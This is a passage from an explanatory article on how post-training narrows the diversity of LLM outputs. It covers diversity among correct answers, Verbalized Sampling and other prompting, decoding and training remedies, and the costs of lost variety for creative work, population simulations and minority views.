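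Narrowing is not inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little diversity. Since the Olmo 3 preference pairs did not come from human raters, these comparisons are better evidence about the whole pipeline than about RLHF.

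### When narrowing is the purpose of training

A model's outputs become less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, and that loss is harmless. To exclude it, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57% to 64% on math problems and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. Most of the narrowing on the programming tests therefore came from removing faulty programs.

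The variety that remains among correct answers is useful because developers often sample several answers and take the most common one. On algebra problems, two models were each right about 49% of the time, but one had twice as much diversity among its correct answers. Majority voting raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7.

Stories and poems have no correct answer, but researchers can measure diversity among only those above a certain quality. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) as finding that preference-tuned models are more diverse when only high-quality outputs count. This can happen even if the outputs overall become more alike. Suppose a base model writes 16 different stories, four of them good, and a tuned model writes 15 good stories built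 on six ideas. The tuned model repeats itself more, but its good stories cover six ideas rather than four.

### Remedies by prompting, decoding and training

A user can recover some variety by changing the request. In Verbalized Sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after, the user asks for five answers and the probability of each. The reasoning is that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the best-known joke, whereas a typical reply to a request for a distribution contains several jokes. Thirty people per task rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

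| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all the gain. For poems and stories, *Verbalized Sampling* did clearly better than a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no such advantage on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% with a plain list and 87.2% when the list included probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with a plain list and 93.8% with probabilities. Asking for several answers at once may therefore matter more than asking for their probabilities.

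Changing how a model samples words has been less successful. If temperature scaling acted on whole answers, a T of 3 would turn the narrowed distribution in the table above back into the original one. It would also divide the reward's influence by three, so bad answers would become more common too. In practice, temperature acts on one token at a time, which makes the correction even cruder. West and Potts found that the preference for 7 persisted when they adjusted for temperature.

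*Artificial Hivemind* tested min-p sampling, a decoding rule meant to increase diversity, and concluded from the weak results that developers need to change training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one rule doesn't rule out other methods. They found that prompting reliably raised measured diversity, so it can recover part of the loss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also claims that changes made when the model is used are not enough, but it tested only switching off the model's reasoning.

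Developers can also change what training rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several such methods. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) selects training pairs to preserve good but rare answers, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Skipping most of the training is a poor solution. The Olmo 3 models trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity but solved 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems, while the reasoning model solved 93%.

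### What the lost variety costs

Individual users may lose little in creative work. AI judges preferred the tuned Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The loss of variety matters more when many people use the same model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites one experiment in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made them more alike, and another in which writing with InstructGPT made people's essays less diverse. A writer can ask for twenty ideas to find an unusual one, but most users will probably take the first answer.

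Narrowing harms simulations of a population more directly, because the spread of answers is what researchers want. If 60% of people would donate to a charity and 40% would refuse, a model that always donates gives the most common answer but describes the population badly. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked for a donation by another model, and compared the amounts with those from real conversations. Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution closer to the human one, and GPT-4.1 with this method matched a small model trained on the human conversations. The simulated people still used more complex language than real ones. Too much variety would also distort a simulation, so researchers need human data to check against.

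The loss is most serious for minority views, because users may not know that an answer is missing. On PRISM, which includes many contested topics, the Olmo 3 reasoning model lost 78% of its semantic diversity. This figure doesn't show which views disappeared, and a single answer that fairly describes several positions could represent minorities better than varied but one-sided answers.

Widely accepted views can disappear too. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, one of the three answer positions won on only 14 of the 107 prompts, although a majority of raters accepted it on 73. A policy trained to give only the winning answer would rarely take that position. Pooling raters' differing values loses information before policy optimization begins, and sampling more answers from the finished model cannot recover a view it has learned to treat as wrong.
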